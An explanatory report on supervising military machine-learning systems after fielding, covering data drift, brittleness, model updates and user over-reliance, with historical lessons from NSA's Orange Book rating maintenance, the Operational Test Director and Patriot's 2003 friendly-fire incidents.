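# Oversight of military machine learning systems after they are fielded

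## Why a tested system can fail later in service

A military machine learning system is a computer system with at least one component that developers fitted to data instead of programming rule by rule. Armed forces use such systems to predict equipment faults, find objects in imagery, steer drones and help staffs plan operations. The Pentagon has more than 300 artificial intelligence projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

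Military organisations test these systems before fielding them (putting them into operational use by military units). A test result holds for the model, surroundings, enemy and users at the time of the test. Any of these can change in service, often without anyone deciding to change them. The purpose of supervision after fielding is to detect such changes and get the system repaired, retested or withdrawn.

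### Three uses with different risks

Predicting helicopter maintenance is a fairly low-risk use of machine learning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an Engine Health Model for the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, a US Army helicopter unit, with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office. According to JAIC's *Mission Ready*, the model estimates the probability of a "hot start", in which an engine overheats during startup and mechanics have to service it. Its inputs include engine pressures, temperatures and speeds, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). A false warning leads to an unnecessary inspection. Missing a hot start can be more serious, since a crew that shuts down its engines mid-mission needs them to start again, but mechanics can still rely on their ordinary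 inspections.

Detecting objects in imagery carries more risk, and how much depends on how the output is used. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. If a detector labels a tractor as a missile launcher, the mistake wastes a minute when an analyst looks again, but it can kill people when the label feeds a decision to strike. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Air Force and Space Force, makes the same distinction.

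Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and battle management platform whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. It contains a language model, which developers train on an enormous body of text so that it can respond to requests in ordinary language. In early 2026 this model was Anthropic's Claude. Staff can use such a model to draft a summary or put a list in order. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together supplied target locations and ranked them by priority in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 (cited in Verkkouutiset, *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*). A careful reader will find it harder to spot a bad ranking than a bad summary, because every item on the list may be accurate while the order is wrong.

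### From training to fielding

A machine learning model turns inputs (pixels, engine readings, text) into outputs (labels, probabilities, sentences), and training fits it to data. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for government test teams, explains that developers show the model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it acquires a procedure, whereas in ordinary programming they design the procedure for computing the best answer themselves. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and few have any plain meaning in terms of the task. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do in an untried case, but generally has to run a trained model on that case to find out. The guidebook accordingly treats older,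 rule-based AI as "just software" and concentrates on machine learning.

Scoring a model requires ground truth, the independently established right answer. For the engine model, this is whether the engine actually started hot. For a detector, it might be the report of a patrol that inspected the vehicle. A ranking of targets has no ground truth this firm, and experienced officers could disagree about the right order long afterwards. Ground truth can also contain too few examples of one outcome. The regiment maintained its helicopters so carefully that nearly all the data showed healthy engines, and the Carnegie Mellon team had to build the physics of the engines into its models to make up for the shortage of failures.

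Developers and testers also need to keep their data apart. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, developers fit the model on training data and tune it on validation data. They share a test set with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers then hold back an independent test set that shares no examples with the other sets and includes cases unlike those in training. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, including language models such as the one in Maven.

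Responsibility for all this falls on several parties:

- The developer builds and trains the model.
- The programme office is the government team that acquires the system and plans its testing.
- The operating unit uses the system.
- The independent evaluator, usually an operational test agency in the US services, judges the system separately from the people who built and bought it.

In practice, the unit that operates a model may also do part of the developer's job. In *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment*, Slusse describes how Carnegie Mellon delivered the engine model as a Python script. The regiment's own software developers then packaged it, deployed it on their network and built a laptop version for use away from base.

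Developmental testing checks during engineering whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out their mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. According to a National Academies study, aircraft traditionally went through one phase and then the other, and testing ended with a later declaration of full operational capability. The study's committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI and other software. Some AI never went through the sequence; for example, the Air Force added Maven's capabilities to major programmes already in service, outside the usual acquisition process.

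### Faults that were there on test day

A system can fail in service even when nothing has changed since it was tested. Comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, and a model can pass with an undetected fault.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) describes an experiment at Google that shows how a tested system can fail later. Researchers used the same training process to produce fifty versions of an image recognition model, all of which did well on the ordinary test. Under stress tests their performance varied widely, and some versions that handled pixelated images well did badly on high-contrast images. The ordinary test could not distinguish the sound versions from the unsound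 ones, a problem known as underspecification.

A trained model may fail at scattered points within its operating limits, because a very small change in input can flip its output. Engineers call this brittleness. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly within its performance envelope, the limits on altitude, speed and weather, so testers can try a few points and estimate what lies between them. Brittleness makes a model's good average score weak evidence about its worst case, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring the two separately. Evaluating a fielded model again is useful even if nothing has changed, since it may reveal a fault that the first tests missed.

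### New surroundings, new sensors and an adapting enemy

The National Academies treat it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In the second, which is less obvious, developers train a weapon's model on many climates but check and tune it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning can fit the model to Europe at the expense of everywhere else, so it may do badly in the tropics even though the training data included them. The mechanism is familiar from civilian machine learning.

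Sensor faults can also change the data a model receives, even when nothing has changed in the world outside. Engineers at Georgia Tech, working with the JAIC and the US Air Force, had to reconstruct corrupted accelerometer readings that affected 6,500 hours of flight data. Moving from archived to live data can cause problems too. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020), the JAIC asked industry for help with its H-60 helicopter project in May 2020. One difficulty it listed was applying models developed on historical data to real-time data.

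Besides the accidental changes caused by weather and worn sensors, a fielded system faces an enemy who alters its images on purpose and looks for the change that does the most harm. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can deceive a machine learning system without breaking into it, by controlling what its sensors pick up. They cite an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to classify it as a mousetrap. They also imagine a US tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so that its crews shoot at their own side two miles away. This scenario is based on a real event in which the crews were deceived without any computer vision, which is a reason not to count every deception as a special weakness of machines.

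Machine learning adds a kind of mistake that a human observer would not make and so would not think to guard against. Testers can rehearse the tricks they know, but once a system is in use, the other side can watch it and invent new ones. "The adversary always gets a vote," retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said at an event covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

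### Changed inputs and changed answers

After a model is trained, the data it receives can change, and so can the correct answer for a given input. Engineers call both kinds of change drift. Snow on a tank changes the picture, but the right label is still "tank". If the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary farm lorries, the lorries look the same, but the right answer to "is this a military target?" may change.

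Novak uses the technical terms covariate shift for a change in the inputs and concept drift for a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. If x is the input and y is the right answer, covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, while P(y | x), the probability of an answer given the input, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x).

Covariate shift may do no harm if the model handles snow well, and statistical comparison of new inputs with old ones can reveal it even when the correct outputs are unknown. Concept drift makes some previously correct outputs wrong, though the inputs may look normal. Detecting it requires fresh ground truth, which in wartime may mean sending someone to look inside the lorry.

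Novak also lists prior probability shift, a change in how common each right answer is. This shift is easy to overlook because the model can go on treating each object exactly as before. For example, a detector that finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects might be run over 1,000 objects in each of two places, with targets making up 20% of the objects in the first place and 2% in the second.

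| Per 1,000 objects | 20% are targets | 2% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 200 | 20 |
| Targets flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Other objects flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Total alerts | 220 | 67 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 82% | 27% |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 94.0% | 94.9% |

For a target share p, the proportion of alerts that are right, called precision, is 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)), where 0.9 is the recall and 0.05 is the false alarm rate. When p falls, there are fewer true alerts, but the number of false alerts stays the same or rises slightly because there are more non-targets to misclassify. Accuracy, the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, rises slightly even as the alerts become much less reliable (last row of the table), so an office that tracked accuracy alone would see a small improvement. To bring precision back to 82% in the quieter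 place, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

Ordinary events can shift the target share like this, such as a unit's transfer from the front to a rear area or a ceasefire. Strictly speaking, a falling target share also changes how inputs relate to correct answers. A blurred shape that was probably a launcher at the front is probably something else in the rear, but the model's parameters are the same in both places.

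### Updates and connected systems

The failures described so far can happen to a model that nobody changes, but armed forces also update their models, with good reason. Shanahan expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years", and he argued that AI without regular updates becomes outdated, especially in a conflict. But each update puts a somewhat different model into service, and the old test results only partly apply to it. The Department of Defense manual notes that training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can also affect its behaviour. Some systems keep learning while in use, so the model changes with no formal update to prompt a test.

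The National Academies study anticipates that the amount of retesting will depend on how much each update changes, and that later versions will usually need less. That is reasonable for small corrections, but it saves little testing when a whole component is replaced. In early 2026 the US administration ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, and the Pentagon named Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible suppliers of a replacement for Claude in Maven, Newsmax reported. What users and testers had learned about how Claude ranked targets would be a poor guide to how its replacement ranks them.

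A model can also be disturbed by a change somewhere else.

The JAIC and the 160th Regiment built a tool that reads mechanics' free-text notes and corrects the codes on H-60 maintenance records, as JAIC (2020) announced. Many of the original codes were too general or named the wrong part of the aircraft. Slusse explains that the corrected codes feed a live list of the faults responsible for the most expense, lost missions and labour in the regiment. The corrections help people who read the list, but they would also change the inputs to any other model trained on the old codes, which could immediately make that model perform worse.

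Maven combines satellite imagery, sensor data, intelligence on enemy troops and information on deployments, so an error in any of these feeds can spread through it. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that a US missile had probably struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 165 people. Unnamed sources familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*. Satellite images indicate that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. This account does not establish that any model was at fault. But if a targeting model did use those coordinates, good test results would not have protected anyone, because the error was in the data it received.

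Learned systems also operate together, and nobody can test every combination, so some will first occur in service. Josh Wallin, who wrote *Safe and Effective* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has asked how drones, unmanned boats and command systems will behave together once operators have stepped back from them.

### Users who trust too much or too little

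Over-reliance on automated advice means accepting an output without the checking that the user would otherwise have done. It tends to grow as users have good experiences with a system, so Waltzman and Szayna recommend that operators observe or interact with the system at regular intervals, before a run of correct outputs makes them overconfident in it. Under-reliance means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped.

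The detector example shows how analysts can come to trust alerts too much or too little without anyone being at fault. An analyst who has worked where 82% of alerts are right has learned, correctly, to act on them. If that analyst moves to the quieter area, the same habit leads to acting on alerts when nearly three in four are wrong. An analyst who starts in the quiet area learns to discount alerts, and will keep discounting them for a while after a transfer to the front, where most of them are right.

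Wallin describes a clear case of too little trust. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency developed a program for aerial dogfighting that beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could take over, the pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. The simulator could measure how well the program fought, but not whether a person sitting in the aircraft would put up with it. Novak similarly distinguishes between the confidence a programme office gains from tests and the confidence of a soldier who has to depend on the system in battle.

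The war with Iran has turned attention to the other error, accepting a machine's recommendation that should have been rejected. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and former officials cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One former official, Steven Feldstein, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly urges that service members learn the limits of these systems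 instead of defaulting to a machine's judgment. These are informed opinions, and only a comparison of recommendations, human decisions and ground truth could show how often analysts in the war made this error.

### When supervision matters less

Supervision takes skilled people, fresh ground truth and time, and for some models it brings little benefit. For example, if the owners of the tool that corrects maintenance codes freeze its parameters, and the same mechanics keep writing the same sort of notes about the same helicopters, its inputs will hardly change. A mistake misfiles a record, which a clerk can correct, so checking a sample occasionally is probably enough. Wallin warns against putting every AI system through the same process, and argues that an administrative system for personnel matters needs very different tests from a weapon.

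There is also reason to leave a sound model alone, because retraining carries its own risk. As the fifty versions at Google suggest, a new version can match the old one on the standard test and still behave differently in conditions the test did not cover. An office that retrains after every small change in its measurements may introduce more faults than it removes.

Freezing a model prevents changes from retraining or from learning in use. It does not prevent changes outside the model, such as a replaced sensor, a new data feed, a move to different terrain or a user's growing complacency. The detector in the example could have been frozen throughout and still failed. Freezing can make matters worse against an enemy, who then has all the time needed to study the same model and find an input that fools it. The maintenance tool needs only occasional checks, more because no enemy is trying to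 fool it than because it is frozen.

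## Evaluating military computers and weapons before machine learning, 1981–2017

Long before it fielded machine learning models, the Department of Defense had to decide how far to rely on a passed test after a software update. Around 1970, its agencies were moving from computers that ran one job at a time in locked vaults to machines that many people used at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to handle occasional classified missions on a computer that people without security clearance also used. An expert panel told the Pentagon that the technology of the time could not keep such a system secure, and in 1972 a second panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

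According to Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the military first paid contractors to build its own secure operating systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the approach so that the government would publish security criteria, computer companies would build commercial products to meet them, and government evaluators would check the results. Lipner reviewed drafts of those criteria, so his history is partly a participant's account.

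### The Computer Security Center and its ratings

In January 1981, Claytor (1981) assigned the job of evaluation to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in the memorandum *DOD Computer Security Evaluation Center*. He acknowledged that other parts of the Department of Defense had concerns about working relationships, though none doubted the need. The Computer Security Center opened later that year. NSA's director, Faurer (1983), in *Computer Security Within NSA*, dated its formal establishment to "just over two years" before November 1983.

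The Department of Defense directive *Computer Security Evaluation Center* (1982) chartered the Center as a separate entity within NSA. It required the Center to set criteria, evaluate products against them and publish an Evaluated Products List. The Center could not keep an unrated computer out of service, and the directive barred buyers from rejecting a product merely because it was missing from the list.

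The Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, on 15 August 1983. The "CSC" in its document number, CSC-STD-001-83, stands for Computer Security Center. In December 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) reissued the book as a department-wide standard.

The Orange Book had a bottom class, D, for products that met the requirements of no higher class, and six classes above it:

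| Class | Name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict who reads their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability, audit records, clearing of reused storage |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels on data, with access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | Structured protection | Stricter design and testing against deliberate break-ins |
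| B3 | Security domains | A security core simple enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical proof about the design |

A product received the highest class for which it met every requirement. An early draft also had a class A2, which would have required proof down to the source code, but the published book described it only as a future possibility.

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* (2023) is a recent copy of instructions from the late 1990s, under the Center's later name. It describes how a product got onto the list. A US company sent NSA a proposal describing the product, its market and the company's finances. NSA evaluators checked whether the design and documents were complete, and could offer advice for a fixed period. A larger team then decided whether the product was ready for evaluation.

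During the evaluation, the vendor trained the NSA team on the product. The team studied the hardware and software design, wrote an assessment and defended it before a Technical Review Board of senior evaluators. It then ran security tests at a site the vendor provided and presented the results to the board. NSA management made the final decision on whether to list the product.

Evaluators assessed a product without considering where it would be used. Other officials, called certifiers and accreditors, had to decide whether a rated computer suited a particular headquarters or network. This division made one rating useful to many buyers, but it also meant that the Center did not monitor products in service.

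### A rating for one version

A rating applied only to the exact version the evaluators had examined. Hammer (1989) explained in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program* that vendors often released a new version every few months and kept several under development at once. Even a small correction produced an unrated product, so buyers could choose either an old rated version or a current unrated one.

The Center could not solve this problem by doing more evaluations. Lipner's table shows a total of 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, about five a year, and some of those were of new versions of products already on the list. Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues (1995) called continual re-evaluation "both impractical and impossible" in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document*.

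Hammer's document set out the alternative, the Rating Maintenance Phase, for classes C1 to B1. NSA announced requirements for the higher classes in 1992. Under this scheme the vendor's own staff did the work that evaluators had done the first time, and NSA checked it. For classes C2 and B1, the mature version worked as follows:

1. During the original evaluation, the vendor wrote a plan for maintaining the rating, and NSA had to approve it. The plan listed every item under control, including source code, test procedures, manuals and design documents.
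2. The vendor named at least one Vendor Security Analyst, an employee who had completed NSA's training and had authority to approve or refuse changes. A senior company officer answered for the whole process.
3. The analyst reviewed the security analysis of every change. This covered direct and indirect effects on the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that together enforce the security rules. It also covered combinations, since two harmless changes can conflict if one removes a condition on which the other depends.
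4. For each change the vendor kept a description, the issues and conclusions of the analysis, a list of the items affected and a record of progress.
5. Before submitting a new version, the vendor reran the security tests. Normally this meant the entire set, because nobody could say with confidence which tests a change had left unaffected. A vendor who wanted to run fewer had to justify it.
6. The vendor and NSA each audited a sample of the records at least once between listings, separately or together. NSA could order further audits if it found signs of failure.
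7. The analyst defended a summary of the changes before the Technical Review Board, and NSA management accepted the new version, rejected it or accepted it on conditions.

NSA took a larger part in classes B2 and above. A board of its evaluators reviewed planned changes, and NSA staff could join the vendor's analysts for work that needed independence. Bergendahl and colleagues explained that the analysts were usually developers, who would be judging a system they had helped to build. These classes also required new attempts to break into the system after most changes.

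Few events automatically required a product to be evaluated again from the beginning. A company that bought a rated product from another had to have it re-evaluated, because NSA had no other way to judge whether the new owner understood the system. Other cases were a matter of judgment. Hammer wrote that most changes to a system's architecture fell outside the scheme, while changes with no effect on the trusted computing base could always stay within it. Small changes could also add up until the product was effectively new. Vendors therefore had to forecast their major changes for two release cycles or eighteen months, whichever was longer, so that the Center could warn them of a coming re-evaluation. Six years later Bergendahl and colleagues conceded that nobody had established an objective measure of "too much" change, and NSA kept the right to end the process whenever it thought a product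 had changed too much.

The scheme also allowed for changes in what counted as passing. NSA periodically issued new interpretations of the Orange Book, which could make part of an already rated product unacceptable. Vendors generally had a year before a new interpretation applied to them. NSA did not want to delay an urgent security repair because the rest of the product did not yet meet the latest interpretation.

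### Delay, cost and doubtful benefit

Under the published timetable, a vendor had to submit its papers four weeks before the board met. The board then had up to a week to make its recommendation, and management up to another week to decide. Even a review without problems could therefore take about six weeks, on top of the vendor's own analysis and testing. This was faster than a full evaluation but slow for a product with a new release every few months.

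Vendors' complaints were mostly about the original evaluations. IBM expected its RACF security product to reach C2, but in 1984 it received C1. According to Lipner, discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones, a control that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Evaluators and vendors also argued over what the Orange Book meant by terms such as "named objects", and an online forum for these arguments gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted extensive design documents even for the lower classes. Some vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not help the vendors' own developers.

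Lipner does not say what any single evaluation cost or how long it took, and Hammer lists the vendor's expenses for rating maintenance (training, planning, record-keeping and reports) without amounts. The objection about cost is credible because it comes from people who did the work, but neither account shows how large the costs were.

A more serious question is whether the ratings made computers harder to attack. In the late 1990s independent researchers began exposing security flaws in commercial products, and rated products did no better than others. In 2014 the American successor to the Center's programme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and replaced it with narrow tests of specified features. Lipner acknowledges that the controls required at C2 are now common, but leaves open whether vendors would have added them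 anyway. He also blames weak demand for the shortage of products at the higher classes, which a better updating procedure could not have fixed.

### An independent judge of weapons

The Center tested products apart from the surroundings in which they would be used. In the case of weapons, Congress was worried that tests were often too unlike combat, as indeed they were. The armed services ran those tests on weapons they wanted to buy, and bad results had to pass through officials whose careers depended on the programme before reaching the Secretary of Defense or Congress. In September 1983, a month after the Orange Book came out, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Operational Test Director).

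Congress protected the Director's independence in Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, so programme managers and service chiefs can neither choose nor remove the person who evaluates their weapons. The Director can give views directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense without any other official's agreement.

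Operational testing of a major weapon programme cannot begin until the Director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. Otherwise, a programme office could get a good result by leaving difficult conditions out of the tests. After the tests, the Director reports to the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results show the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat. The programme cannot move from limited to full production until they receive this report. The Director also reports to Congress every year.

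These powers help the office gather and report information but give it little ability to compel action. The Secretary can buy a weapon despite an unfavourable report, though Congress will know. The department also controls the office's money and staffing, and it cut the office's staff heavily in 2025. For systems already in service, the main limitation is that the firmest legal barrier comes before full production, and a weapon does not have to pass it again when a new war exposes it to different conditions.

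### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that engineers programmed rule by rule, with no learned component. Its radar tracks airborne objects, and its software classifies them by comparing their speed, height and path with stored criteria. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Crews can let the system run largely automatically, since an incoming missile may leave them very little time to respond.

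In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar was targeting his aircraft and fired a missile at the radar.

The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2004. Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The aircraft met the criteria for that class, which were broad enough to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile found around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq had.

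Other factors also contributed. The Tornado did not reply to the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was working alone and its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it had little access to the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on dealing with false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

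The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that the system had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but that its largely automatic operation, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions. The Army had designed Patriot for heavy missile attacks and had trained crews to trust the software, but in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties.

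Those figures produce the same effect as moving the detector from the front to a quiet area. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks, so nearly one alarm in three would have been false. The software had more chances for error than there were sorties, because dozens of batteries could each observe the same aircraft many times.

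The Defense Science Board noted that electronic identification had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had secured a proper fix. Nobody had been made responsible for acting on what the exercises showed. The mismatch with the air traffic over Iraq was harder to foresee from a test range, because it is expensive to fly thousands of friendly sorties past a large network of batteries.

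### What carries over to learned models

Much of the Rating Maintenance Phase would suit a machine learning system with few changes. An evaluator of a learned model also needs to know exactly which version a result belongs to, what has changed since and who approved it. The rule about rerunning the whole test set matters more for a retrained model, because its behaviour can change in unexpected places. The Operational Test Director's legal position is relevant too, because a programme office has the same reasons to prefer an easy test whether engineers wrote the software or trained it.

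Analyzing individual changes works poorly for machine learning models. In the 1980s and 1990s, vendors had to be able to make line-by-line comparisons of two versions of a product, and an analyst could trace a changed line to the security rule it affected. An analyst cannot trace the changes in a model's parameters after retraining in the same way.

The underlying problem is that trained models lack a complete specification. The 1972 panel wanted the part of a computer that enforces security to be small and simple enough to analyse and test completely. An evaluator could then compare it with a written policy on who may read what. No one can write equivalent rules for recognising a tank from its pixels, which is why developers train a model instead. Evaluators have examples with correct answers, and can only sample the inputs that those examples don't cover.

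The disputes over "named objects" show that the contrast is one of degree. Patriot also had written rules that proved unsuitable, but the British board could read them, identify the one that was too broad and recommend a narrower one. If a learned classifier made the same mistake, investigators would have no such rule to read. They could add friendly aircraft on similar flight paths to the training data, retrain the model and test it again, but they could not be sure that they had removed the cause.

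The Center also assumed that an unaltered product still deserved its rating. That was reasonable for a computer judged apart from its surroundings, at least until someone discovered a flaw. A scheme that waits for the vendor to report a new version would miss failures in a machine learning model that has not changed.

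## The first central AI office and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2018–2022

In June 2018 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Patrick Shanahan, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). According to *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (Pomerleau, 2022), the armed services were running their own AI projects, and the Pentagon wanted a clearinghouse for them. The JAIC at first answered to the Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for the department's networks and computers. In January 2021 Congress moved it up a level, and its director then reported to the Deputy Secretary.

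The JAIC's main purpose was to get more AI into use. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research organisation RAND, described the office's mandate as "scaling" AI, which meant taking it beyond prototypes and isolated uses to the whole department. The JAIC organised its work into mission initiatives, each building AI for one area such as logistics. It also ran the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing and testing models.

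### The testing team

By May 2020 the JAIC had six mission initiatives and a Test, Evaluation, and Assessment team, led by Jane Pinelis, to test everything the initiatives produced. According to the JAIC, the team ran operational tests and two narrower kinds: algorithm tests, which score the model by itself, and system tests, which check it as part of the finished software or machine. The team also drafted standards and advised on ethical risks during design. The department had adopted its AI Ethical Principles a few months earlier.

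The team's main tool was a test harness, software that runs a model on a set of test inputs and calculates its accuracy and other measures. The team bought one for the logistics initiative and installed it on the Joint Common Foundation. The harness ran vendors' models on representative data, and the team used the scores to recommend which models to field. The team planned to extend the harness to the other initiatives and eventually to testers across the department.

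A test harness can also help after fielding, but only if someone keeps supplying new test data with known correct answers. An unchanged model will normally get the same score on an unchanged test set, however much the world has changed since the set was made.

The team was short of people, and Pinelis was trying to recruit more testers and analysts. The JAIC turned to contractors to provide testing on a larger scale. In February 2021 it asked for bids on a set of agreements worth up to $249.5 million. It expected to sign 15 to 25 of them, each open for orders for five years, according to Edwards (2021), *DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP*. Any part of the US government could buy testing through these agreements, according to DEFTECH's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021).

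A year later JAIC announced agreements with 79 companies, each worth up to $15 million. Together these limits came to about $1.2 billion, nearly five times the original ceiling. But a blanket purchase agreement only sets terms in advance, and no testing happens until an office places an order, so these sums don't show how much testing offices bought.

Pomerleau lists fourteen categories of service, from building data sets to operational tests and project management. None covers monitoring fielded models, though an office could presumably order a repeat test under several of them. The JAIC called the arrangement "decentralized". In practice, the office that owned a model decided whether to order a test and what to ask for.

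### The Black Hawk project

The JAIC's work to reduce unscheduled maintenance on the H-60 Black Hawk helicopter shows what it could do for a system in use. Major Brandon Robinson, the project's deputy director, said in a profile that the JAIC published that it would develop common methods for collecting data, training models and running them on nearly live data. The services would then build their own predictive maintenance models and extend them to more aircraft. The JAIC's partners included the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, several Army offices and the Air Force's maintenance offices.

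One product was the tool that corrects the codes on maintenance records. By December 2020 the JAIC considered it fully operational, and it had corrected more than 400,000 old entries. It also suggested codes to mechanics as they wrote new ones. The regiment paid to adapt it to two other helicopters, the MH-47 and the MH-6. A maintenance official at the Army's special operations aviation command estimated that, with the JAIC's help, the command began using predictive maintenance three to five years earlier than it could have alone.

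The project is a much weaker example of supervision after fielding. When the JAIC announced the tool, it gave no error rate for the corrections and did not name anyone who would check them later. There is no public evidence of later monitoring. Perhaps nobody did any, or perhaps the special operations regiment did not publish the results because it saw no reason to.

Monitoring this tool would have been harder than it looks, because its suggestions affect the records an evaluator would use to score it. If a busy mechanic accepts whatever code the tool suggests, the record will match the model's suggestion even when it is wrong. To get independent ground truth, an experienced mechanic would have to code a sample of notes without seeing the suggestions. The MH-47 would need its own sample because it has different parts.

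The stakes are low, but a wrong code could misfile a repair and also count against a mechanic. The JAIC noted that the corrected records also show each mechanic's experience, which the regiment uses for assignments, performance assessments and civil aviation credentials.

### What the JAIC could compel

An oversight body needs a way to get evidence about a system. The order that founded the JAIC required the services to coordinate with it on AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. This could alert the JAIC to large projects, but coordination does not amount to a right to see test results or operating data. A cheap model could escape even this requirement, and a model's cost is a poor indicator of the harm it can do.

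Tarraf and colleagues examined the arrangement in 2019, holding 59 interview sessions at the Department of Defense, nine at other federal bodies, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They found that the department had not given the JAIC the visibility, authority and resources it needed, making its job "exceedingly difficult". They recommended that the JAIC review AI investments across the department once or twice a year with the other offices concerned.

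The JAIC had commissioned this study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and had no such interest, later found related problems. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that the department's inventory of AI activities was incomplete and left out classified work, and that the department had not finished defining which organisations were responsible for what. Nobody can supervise a fielded model without knowing that it exists, and some of the models that most need supervision are likely to be classified.

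The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and had carried out six by August 2026. The remaining one, to define roles and responsibilities, was still open, and officials expected to finish it by April 2027, five years after the report.

In practice, the JAIC obtained data by agreement. This worked with the 160th Regiment, which wanted the tools and had its own developers. It would work less well with a programme office that expected an unfavourable result.

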